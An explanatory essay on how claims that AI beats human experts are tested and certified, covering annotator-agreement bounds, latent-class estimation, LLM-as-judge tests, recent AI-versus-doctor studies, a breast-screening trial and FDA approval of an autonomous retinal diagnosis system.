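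A program can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another, though researchers have often assumed it can't. If two annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect program would agree with each of them on 80%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) build on this difference in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, where they propose a way to show that a program is more accurate than the average annotator even though nobody knows the true labels.

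### Two bounds

The method compares the highest accuracy the annotators could have with the lowest accuracy the program could have. Researchers can calculate both from how often the annotators and the program agree.

Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that another annotator got right as on items in general. This is usually plausible, because easy items tend to be easy for everybody. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the accuracies of two annotators, it follows that

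P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right) ≥ aᵢaⱼ

Averaging aᵢaⱼ over all pairs, with each annotator also paired with herself, gives the square of the average accuracy. The average annotator's accuracy is therefore at most

U = √(mean pairwise agreement)

For example, if the mean agreement is 81%, the annotators are right at most 90% of the time on average. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often, which raises U and makes it harder for a program to pass.

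An annotator always agrees with herself, so including self-comparisons inflates U when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues leave them out in practice. The difference disappears as the number of annotators grows, but leaving them out can set U too low with a few annotators of unequal skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of yes-or-no items. U is then the square root of 0.6, or about 77%, although their average accuracy is 80%.

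For the program, the bound is L, the share of items on which it gives the same answer as the annotators' combined label. Benchmarks normally report this figure as accuracy. Here the assumption is that, where the combined label is wrong, the program gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then

L = P(both right) + P(both wrong in the same way) ≤ P(both right) + P(only the program right)

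and the last two terms add up to the program's true accuracy. Suppose the combined label is wrong on 10 items out of 100. The program matches it on 88 of the other 90, repeats 3 of the 10 mistakes and answers 5 of the 10 correctly. L is 91%, but the program is right on 93%.

If L is greater than U, the program is more accurate than the average annotator, but not necessarily more accurate than the best annotator or the majority vote.

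### Tests with known answers

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks where they knew the answers. They generated 100 pictures for each task, each with 20 to 40 objects, and asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. This could be difficult. For example, one picture had 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow. The workers averaged 83.6% on colours, which had three options, and 54.2% on shapes, which had five.

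Both assumptions held. On pictures that another worker had labelled correctly, a worker's accuracy was 85.0% for colours and 58.6% for shapes, slightly above the averages. Where the workers' combined label was wrong, both image-recognition programs always named the right colour. On shapes, the weaker program was right in 57.9% of these cases and the stronger one in 89.5%. Those percentages match 11 and 17 pictures out of 19, so the check probably used few pictures.

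The bounds also stayed on the correct side of the true accuracies. The stronger program passed when more than four workers had labelled the colours and more than six had labelled the shapes. The weaker program was only slightly better than the workers at colours, and the method could not clearly separate them.

These tasks were an easy test of the assumption about the program, because both programs learned from separately generated pictures rather than the workers' labels and so could not pick up the workers' mistakes. But most programs that researchers would want to certify have learned from human labels.

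### From a margin to a confidence score

Agreement rates measured on a limited number of items can be too high or too low by chance. The confidence score takes this into account by dividing the margin between L and U into two allowances for error, one for each bound. In the simpler version, with N items,

t_u = (L − U)/2

t_l = L − √(t_u + U²)

S = 1 − exp(−2N t_u²) − exp(−2N t_l²)

Each exponential is an upper limit on the probability that an error exceeds its allowance, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. So if the assumptions hold, the method's conclusion will be right with probability at least S.

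Xu and colleagues applied this to published results on two language tests. In SNLI, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The best programs they considered date from 2020.

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| U (annotators) | 0.879 | 0.939 |
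| L (best program) | 0.919 | 0.971 |
| Items (N) | 10,000 | 1,821 |
| t_u | 0.0200 | 0.0160 |
| t_l | 0.0287 | 0.0235 |
| First exponential | 0.0003 | 0.394 |
| Second exponential | below 0.0001 | 0.133 |
| Score (S) | 0.9997 | 0.473 |

The margins are similar, but SNLI has over five times as many items. The score of 0.473 is only a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't mean that the program is probably worse than people. Dividing the margin in the best way raises the score to 0.62. BERT-large, an earlier program, also beat the annotators' bound on SST-2, by 0.949 to 0.939, but its score was below zero, so the method gave no guarantee.

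The SNLI result depends heavily on leaving out the self-comparisons. With them included, U is 0.904, and the same calculation gives a score below 0.6. Leaving them out is easier to defend here than with a fixed group of five, because the five labels for each item came from a large pool of people, but the formal proof covers only the figure that includes them.

### When most annotators make the same mistake

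The confidence score allows for chance in the choice of items, but not for a false assumption. Suppose many annotators do a yes-or-no task. Each is right 95% of the time on 80% of the items, but only 40% of the time on the other 20%, which are misleading. Within each group of items, the annotators err independently. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%, or 84%.

With enough annotators, the majority is right on practically every ordinary item and wrong on practically every misleading one. A program that copies the majority has an L of 1.0. Two annotators agree on 90.5% of the ordinary items (0.95² + 0.05²) and 52% of the misleading ones (0.4² + 0.6²), or 82.8% overall, so U is 0.91. The program passes, and on 10,000 items its confidence score is practically 1. But it is right on only 80% of the items, four percentage points below the average annotator.

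The assumption about the annotators is true here, since an annotator is right on about 90% of the items that another gets right, compared with 84% of all items. The assumption about the program is false, because the program never gives the true answer when the majority is wrong.

Better programs do worse under this procedure. All the programs below get every ordinary item right and differ only on the misleading ones.

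| Program | Agrees with the majority (L) | True accuracy | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| Right on 30% of misleading items | 94% | 86% | Yes |
| Right on 60% of misleading items | 88% | 92% | No |
| Always right | 80% | 100% | No |

The damage depends on how many items are misleading. With these accuracies, copying the majority is worse than being an average annotator only if more than about 11% of the items are misleading. On a simple task such as naming the object in a photograph, the share is probably far smaller. But professional opinion can be wrong about a whole class of cases, as American pediatricians' old advice on peanuts was. A program trained on that advice would have repeated it and been scored as accurate for agreeing with the profession.

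### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Statisticians were estimating error rates without an answer key long before Xu and colleagues. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients and nobody knows who is right. They treated each patient's true category as a hidden, or latent, class. The method starts with a rough guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake. It then revises the categories, giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

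A simplified version with three judges shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and the judges err independently. If pᵢⱼ is how often judges i and j agree, then

2pᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose an AI agrees with one doctor on 74% of cases and with another on 66%, while the doctors agree with each other on 62%. If all three do better than chance, the AI must be right 90% of the time and the doctors 80% and 70%. The same agreement rates would arise if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the result depends on assuming that the judges do better than chance.

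Giving two diagnostic tests to a single population doesn't provide enough information to estimate their accuracy when no one knows who has the disease. S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that giving both tests to two populations with different disease rates can provide enough. In each population, both tests can be positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The frequencies of these four outcomes sum to one, so each population supplies three independent figures. The resulting six figures are enough to estimate two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition, and that each test is as accurate in one population as in the other.

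Latent-class methods give an estimate for each judge, whereas Xu and colleagues' method gives only bounds. Latent-class methods can also treat the AI as one more judge, without a combined human label. But they usually require the judges' errors to be independent, which Xu and colleagues' bound on the annotators does not. Real judges' errors often aren't independent, as Hossain and colleagues found with their ten language-model judges.

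In the example with misleading items, the three-judge formula also ranks the copying program above people. The program agrees with each annotator on 88% of the items, and two annotators agree with each other on 82.8%. The formula estimates the program's accuracy at about 97% and the annotators' at about 90%, but the true figures are 80% and 84%.

More elaborate models let some items be harder than others, but no analysis of the votes alone can solve this problem, because the votes are equally compatible with a program that beats the annotators and one that does worse. If the true answers to the misleading items were reversed, every vote would stay the same, but the annotators would be right on 60% of those items and 88% overall, and the copying program would be right every time.

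### Can a language model take an annotator's place?

A researcher with 50,000 texts to label may only need a language model that can do an annotator's job, even if it doesn't beat people. Whether a model can do a person's job is also a question when language models grade other AI systems' answers, which is now common because it is quick and cheap. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test to answer it. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

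The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the model's label or the absent annotator's label agrees better with the labels of those who remain. The model then beats that annotator if

ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

by a statistically significant amount. Here ρ_model is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_human is the reverse, so ties count for both. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for untrained online workers. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them at once.

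Suppose the model agrees better with the others on 15 of 100 items, the absent expert agrees better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_human is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference. The model passes when ε is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1, although the expert is, if anything, slightly better. Passing can therefore justify using the model to save money, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate.

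Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, now well out of date, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one wording of the instructions. Results varied widely within a single subject. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour features, but the models did less well on asymmetry and irregular borders.

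They also prove that a model that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible ρ_model, 1. The model ties with the absent annotator if she voted with the majority, and otherwise its label matches more of the remaining annotators than hers does. The copying program in the invented example would therefore get a perfect result here too.

A model can also pass easily when the labels are unbalanced. In one set of ratings for how consistent summaries were with their source, experts gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that gave every summary the top score would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rarer labels more weight. They also warn that someone could make a model pass by choosing weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed.

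*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that drops the requirement that the same annotators label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how the swap changes agreement within the panel. It scores agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human panel scores 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel has to score above 0.56 by more than chance can explain.

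Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with standard instructions, and in 95 when each model used the instructions that suited it best. Every model passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. A pass means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

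In a simulation where models shared the annotators' bias, those less accurate than the annotators still passed the test under 5% of the time. But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect mistakes that a model shares with the annotators.

When researchers have no human grades, they sometimes compare language-model graders with one another. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Five language models graded the coach's responses on seven measures. On six of the seven, the rankings from two models that an institution could run on its own computers matched those from two commercial models about as closely as the commercial models' rankings matched each other.

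The comparison exposed some faults, such as responses that had been cut short and one grader's accusations of invented facts that no other grader supported, but it could not show that the grades were right. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had written the training examples and the reference answers, and no dental expert had checked them. DeShong and colleagues say that graders can agree because they share a bias. They propose having experts grade the responses without seeing the models' scores, but have not yet done so.

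### What independently verified labels add

A small set of labels from a source other than the annotators' opinions, such as biopsies or later events, can test assumptions that the annotators' votes can't. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some wherever possible to check the assumptions they make. In the example with misleading items, a random sample of 100 verified items would include about 20 on which the majority was wrong. If the assumption about the program were true, the program should be right on at least half of these. The copying program would be right on none, a result that would occur in only about one in a million samples if it had a 50% chance of being right on each item. Even 25 verified items would include about five of the majority's mistakes, and the program's getting all five wrong would be good reason for suspicion.

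Such a check has given encouraging results on one easy task. CIFAR-10H is a collection of small photographs, each with labels from many people and an original label that can serve as the key. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and instructions. Nine were at least as accurate as the annotators, and eight of those passed the replacement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. People rarely mistake a ship for a frog, so the annotators shared few mistakes that the test could miss.

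Verified labels also allow a direct comparison between a model and human annotators. In the invented example, about 160 randomly chosen items, each labelled by many annotators, would give an 80% chance of detecting that the copying program is less accurate than the average annotator. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test by comparing the model and each person with the verified label and setting ε to zero. In their illustration, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

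If verification is expensive, a single trusted expert can supply the labels, and the test shows whether the model or a group of non-expert annotators matches the expert better. This helps only if the expert knows what the annotators don't. An expert who shares their misconception would give the same wrong answers as the majority on misleading items.

The verified items also have to include some on which everyone, including the program, gave the same answer. Items on which the program and the majority disagree seem the most likely to contain a mistake, but checking only those would miss every error the copying program makes, because it never disagrees with the majority.

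## What have studies comparing AI with doctors found?

Medicine has the fullest record of comparisons between AI and experts, and early claims were much stronger than the evidence supported. In 2020, the *BMJ* published a review of nearly 100 studies of programs that read medical scans. Fortune (2020) reported that 77 of the 81 studies without randomized testing compared the program with doctors in their summaries, and 23 of those summaries described it as superior. The review found that only nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning that they tested the program on new patients as they arrived. The typical comparison group had four experts.

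Four studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in 2026 tested systems built on large language models. MIRA, from a team in Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a simulated hospital record system. AMIE is a medical chatbot from Google. The other two systems are o1-preview, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO.

| | Cases | Doctors | Standard | AI | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
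| MIRA | 311 past emergency cases | 4 specialists; 6 residents and specialists | Diagnosis in the hospital record | 87.8% | 78.1%; 71.1% |
| AMIE | 100 invented cases, played by actors | 21 primary care doctors | Specialists' ratings, with guidelines as the reference | 95% | 72% |
| o1-preview | 76 past emergency cases | 2 senior doctors | Other doctors' view of whether the diagnosis was exact or very close | 67.1% | 55.3%; 50.0% |
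| MAI-DxO | Published hard cases, from a set of 304 | Generalists | Published diagnosis | 83.2% | 36.1% |

The AMIE figures are for the overall treatment plan at the first visit, and the o1-preview figures are for the moment a patient arrives. All four systems worked without a doctor's help, and none of their answers affected a real patient's care.

### Recorded diagnoses

The MIRA team took its cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from an American teaching hospital. A second AI program played the patient, using the documented history. MIRA and the doctors questioned it, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that both had the same eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions. The scores in the table come from The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.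 By those scores, MIRA matched the recorded diagnosis in about 30 more cases than the four specialists did.

*Nature*'s referees questioned whether the recorded diagnoses were a sound answer key. According to the team's reply in the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper, a board-certified physician reviewed 90 of the shared cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. That suggests the record's error rate is probably below about 3%, which is too low to explain a lead of almost ten points.

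The way the team chose its cases is a bigger problem. It kept only patients whose first diagnosis in the emergency department agreed with their diagnosis on leaving hospital. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also means the team selected cases that the treating doctors had got right, so those doctors would have scored close to 100%. The study therefore can't show that MIRA diagnoses better than doctors who have the patient in front of them. It also omits the misleading cases where a better judge would be most useful.

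The specialists in the study scored only 78.1%, even though the reviewing physician agreed with every diagnosis they were scored against, because the reviewer had all the test results and the specialists had to ask for them. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the records, compared with roughly 28% to 35% for the doctors, so part of its lead may come from gathering more information. One referee objected that a system which is more accurate because it orders more tests may simply be more expensive. The team replied that the extra tests were blood tests, which do little harm, not scans.

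Ordering extra tests also gave an advantage in the simulation that it wouldn't give in a hospital. The system returned "N/A" for any test the original doctors hadn't ordered, so getting a result meant they had thought the test worth doing, which is a clue to the diagnosis. Microsoft's simulation can supply plausible results for tests that were never done. The MIRA team rejected that approach because an invented result might be medically wrong, especially for a patient who takes many drugs. Neither approach reproduces what happens when a doctor orders a new test for a real patient.

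The referees also found that the scoring had created a gap between MIRA and the doctors. In the first version of the paper, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking, and the doctors matched 5.1%. Some doctors had written "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, and the scoring counted it as matching no drugs. The team changed the rule to give such instructions full credit. A new group of board-certified doctors then differed from the records in only 11.5% of decisions, and some of those differences may have been acceptable alternatives.

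The team acknowledges two other weaknesses that could favour MIRA. The simulated patient drew on summaries written after the fact, so it probably described its symptoms more clearly than a frightened person in pain would. MIMIC-IV is also public, so the models behind MIRA may have been trained on it.

The o1-preview study used the original patient records instead of a simulated patient. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the model at three points between arrival and admission, giving it only what the record contained at the time. According to Medical Brief, the record at arrival typically held only vital signs, demographic details and a few sentences from a nurse. Two other senior doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. According to the paper, as quoted in Reason, the model's lead was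 largest at arrival.

Those percentages correspond to 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. A difference of nine patients isn't conclusive. For example, if only the model was right on 17 patients and only the better doctor was right on 8, the 95% interval for the model's lead would run from about −1 to +24 percentage points. The test also measures how well a doctor can diagnose from a nurse's note, which isn't how doctors work.

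### Guidelines

AMIE's test went beyond diagnosis to treatment. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe how actors played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. Each consultation ran over three visits by text chat. Ten specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

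The preprint reported that 88% of AMIE's plans at the first visit were appropriate, compared with 74% of the doctors' plans, whereas The Decoder gives 95% and 72% for the published version. In the preprint, this difference was no longer significant at later visits. The most consistent gap was in precision. Specialists considered AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 94% of first visits, compared with 67% for the doctors, and the gap was still at least 20 percentage points at later visits. The doctors were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at both follow-up visits, though chance could explain that.

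The researchers wrote each case around two published guidelines and, according to BMJ Group's *BMJ Best Practice*, derived the correct management plans from them. They also designed AMIE to consult guidelines. One part talks to the patient while another retrieves about six guideline documents, drafts four plans and merges them into one with citations. The doctors could search the same 627 documents, but nobody can read six guidelines of 30 to 50 pages each during a consultation. The result is good evidence that AMIE follows written guidance more closely than the doctors did, which would be useful to a hospital that wants its staff to follow guidelines.

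It is much weaker evidence about what happens to patients. Guidelines can be mistaken, as the old advice on peanuts was, and a good doctor sometimes departs from one because a particular patient has another illness or won't take a drug. The raters could allow for some of this. But the scripts also fixed how each patient would respond to treatment and what later tests would show, so a better plan at the first visit couldn't make a patient any healthier at the second.

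The precision scores have a problem similar to that of MIRA's drug scores, since a doctor who writes down a drug without its dose may still know the dose. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh quoted by The Decoder, said that many of the reported advantages concerned the precision and completeness of plans rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. When specialists and actors rated ten aspects of how each side managed the patient, they typically preferred AMIE in 42% of comparisons and the doctor in 8%, with the rest tied or unrated. The preference for AMIE may reflect better care, fuller answers or both.

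AMIE and MIRA both use models that are now old. In an additional experiment, Google's researchers ran AMIE's system on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it lost almost all of its advantage over the model alone. Current general-purpose systems may therefore do as well as AMIE or better, but they would have to be tested against doctors to find out by how much.

### Selected hard cases

AI's largest leads over doctors come from the most difficult cases. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the cases in Microsoft's study were published because they were atypical, and that their outcomes were already known. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) adds that the doctors were generalists, not specialists working together. In practice, a generalist would usually refer such a patient to a specialist, which would be the right decision but wouldn't have earned credit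 in this test.

A lead on rare cases is weak evidence about ordinary practice. Suppose that one patient in 100 has an illness as puzzling as these, and that the AI is 47 points more accurate than doctors on those patients. If it were half a point less accurate on the other 99, it would have no overall advantage. It could easily fall that far behind if it sometimes suggested a rare disease when a patient had a cold.

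Some evidence suggests that the lead shrinks as cases become more ordinary. MAI-DxO led by 47 points on the journal's cases and by 33.5 on emergency cases. Reason reports that on case studies, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for doctors, a lead of roughly 48 points. On the emergency records, it led the two doctors by 12 and 17 points. The lead did not disappear in either study, and the type of case may not account for the whole change, because different doctors took part in the different tests.

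Microsoft's study addresses one objection to MIRA. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that the study's test records the cost of visits and diagnostic tests as well as accuracy. According to Medical Economics, the company said in 2025 that MAI-DxO had used fewer diagnostic resources than the doctors, which would mean its advantage didn't come from ordering every test.

### Trials with real patients

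The strongest evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. MASAI, a trial in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

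The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. This partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes, because many tumours that everyone missed will become apparent within two years. The researchers published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, a year after reporting the cancers found at screening.

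| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher as "not inferior", so the trial met its target without showing that AI reduced interval cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, a large reduction in work for a screening service that is short of radiologists.

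The higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening in the standard group. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, and treatment would not help those women. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would help to settle this, but that will take many more years.

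The Swedish MASAI trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that the program alone reads mammograms better than radiologists do. Reason magazine nevertheless mentions the trial in an article headed "AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests".

In studies of language models in patient care, a clinician also stays in charge. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians used a program that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the program. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain that difference. Most people who visit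 a clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may be hard to detect in how patients feel.

AMIE has also been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), people chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic, and their doctors received a transcript and summary. The doctors called this preparation helpful in 75% of 44 surveys and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. They said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared. These answers show that doctors liked the system, but they don't show whether the changes were improvements.

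### AI alone and AI with a person

The four studies from 2026 tested AI alone, on past or invented cases, while the studies with real patients tested AI together with a clinician. Even combined, these studies don't show that AI alone is more reliable than doctors in practice, because a system's performance alone is a poor guide to its performance with a person, and vice versa.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results on human-AI teams included at least 20 experiments in medicine. According to Medical Economics, working together improved the results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made them significantly worse when the AI alone did better. If that holds for today's systems, a trial of doctors assisted by a very good AI will understate what the AI could do alone. MASAI suggests that the results of working together depend heavily on how the work is divided. Its program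 mainly decided how many radiologists would read a scan, so they didn't have to judge each time whether to overrule it.

Patients may also use the AI themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the scenario directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the several they received. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but their accuracy on complete case descriptions didn't carry over to the people using them.

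### Criticism and replies

In *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) argue that such claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. Their article is a comment offering advice to authors, editors and peer reviewers, not a systematic review, and it came out before all four studies.

This kind of pressure worked in the peer review of MIRA. The first version of the paper claimed that the system significantly outperformed six human physicians. Because four of the six were still in training, a referee asked the team to limit the claim to that cohort in a simulated record system. The team narrowed its wording and repeated the comparison with four board-certified doctors. It also explained that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine and that residents provide much of its emergency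 department care, so the first group was less unusual than the referees had thought. Four specialists, also the median in the 2020 review, are still too few to represent a profession.

The researchers have good reasons to use simulations. It would be wrong to let an untested system treat emergency patients, and only a simulation can give the AI and the doctor exactly the same patient. The MIRA team adds that using human actors would have limited the number of cases it could run. The researchers could also argue that no single fault in an answer key explains all four results, since a mistaken hospital record can't have helped AMIE and a guideline can't have helped MAI-DxO.

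This last reply is reasonable, but all four studies may favour AI because the doctors had to work from text, without what they would normally learn by seeing and examining the patient. The effect on their scores is unknown, and it could be larger than a ten-point lead.

Researchers could compare AI with doctors in ordinary care without putting patients at risk. An AI would record its diagnosis for each new patient, hidden from the staff, while doctors examined and treated the patient as usual. Months later, other doctors who didn't know either diagnosis would establish what the patient had. The treating doctors would keep all their normal advantages, and the study would include the hospital's usual mix of cases. The hospital would still have to follow up some patients whom its doctors had judged healthy, because an illness that only the AI suspected might otherwise go undetected. Google has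 launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual care, where doctors see patients only through a screen and so would have fewer of their normal advantages.

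## Who certifies such claims, and what does a certificate attest?

Few hospitals have time to weigh the published comparisons themselves, so they look for a regulator's approval. Most certificates attest something limited, such as that the system reached a fixed score or that its developer followed a required process, but they are easy to misread as confirmation that the system beats doctors.

### The first autonomous diagnosis

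In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

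*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Before the trial began, the developers froze the program and discussed the performance targets with the FDA. The program had to show a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy, and 819 of them had both a usable result from the program and a complete reference grading.

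The reference grades came from a specialist centre in Wisconsin that reads retinal images for major drug trials. Its readers had better evidence than the program. Expert photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a separate scan measured swelling. According to Innolitics, a consultancy whose database summarizes FDA filings, the readers decided the grades by majority vote.

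Of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, the program caught 173 and missed 25. Of the 621 without it, the program cleared 556 and wrongly flagged 65. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, so it met both targets. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues also recalculated the results as if the program had been wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, and they still rejected the hypothesis that the program was inadequate. The trial's threshold for rejecting that hypothesis was therefore lower than its 85% target.

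The trial did not give any doctors the same test as the program. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those doctors saw different patients, and their results vary too much to provide a single human baseline. The trial shows how often the program agrees with a very good reading centre, but gives only weak evidence of how it compares with an eye doctor.

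That may be all a clinic needs to know, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, and for many patients the alternative to the program is no examination. Other developers have used the same kind of standard. According to Innolitics, EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, was tested in a trial of 655 people and scored against a reading centre's grades. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a later system with over 1,200 patients, also scored against a reading centre's experts.

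The FDA also checked how the developer had built IDx-DR. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* lists a hazard analysis, the software requirements and the design documents among the material submitted. These documents can reveal a fault that testing on 819 patients would miss, but they don't measure accuracy.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and the margin

The "superiority endpoints" in the IDx-DR trial required the program to do better than fixed thresholds. In a trial that compares an AI with doctors, superiority means doing better than the doctors. Let d be the AI's accuracy minus the doctors'. The AI is superior if the whole confidence interval for d lies above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −δ, where δ is a margin the researchers fix in advance.

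Suppose doctors catch 85% of cases and an AI catches 84%, with an interval for the difference from −4 to +2 percentage points. The AI is non-inferior if the margin is 5 points but not if it is 3. The data can't determine which margin is right. A regulator who chooses 5 points accepts that the AI might miss up to 50 more of every 1,000 ill patients than doctors would, presumably in return for some other benefit. The margin in the Swedish breast-screening trial allowed a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher with AI, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

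Wider access can justify a generous margin. If eye doctors catch 85% of cases but see only half of patients, they find 425 of every 1,000 people with the disease. A program that catches 80% but reaches 90% of patients finds 720. The same margin would be much harder to defend in a hospital where every patient already sees a specialist.

Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let accuracy decline gradually. If each new version may be up to 2 points worse than the last, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without any version failing its test. This is a practical concern because the FDA clears many devices as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Testing every version against the original standard prevents the gradual decline.

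### Driving, where the law names a human comparator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is unusual in using human drivers as the standard for safety. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. In 2025, the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

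The wording resembles the older offence of dangerous driving, which covers driving far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that standard to how someone drove in a particular situation. Crash statistics instead cover everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

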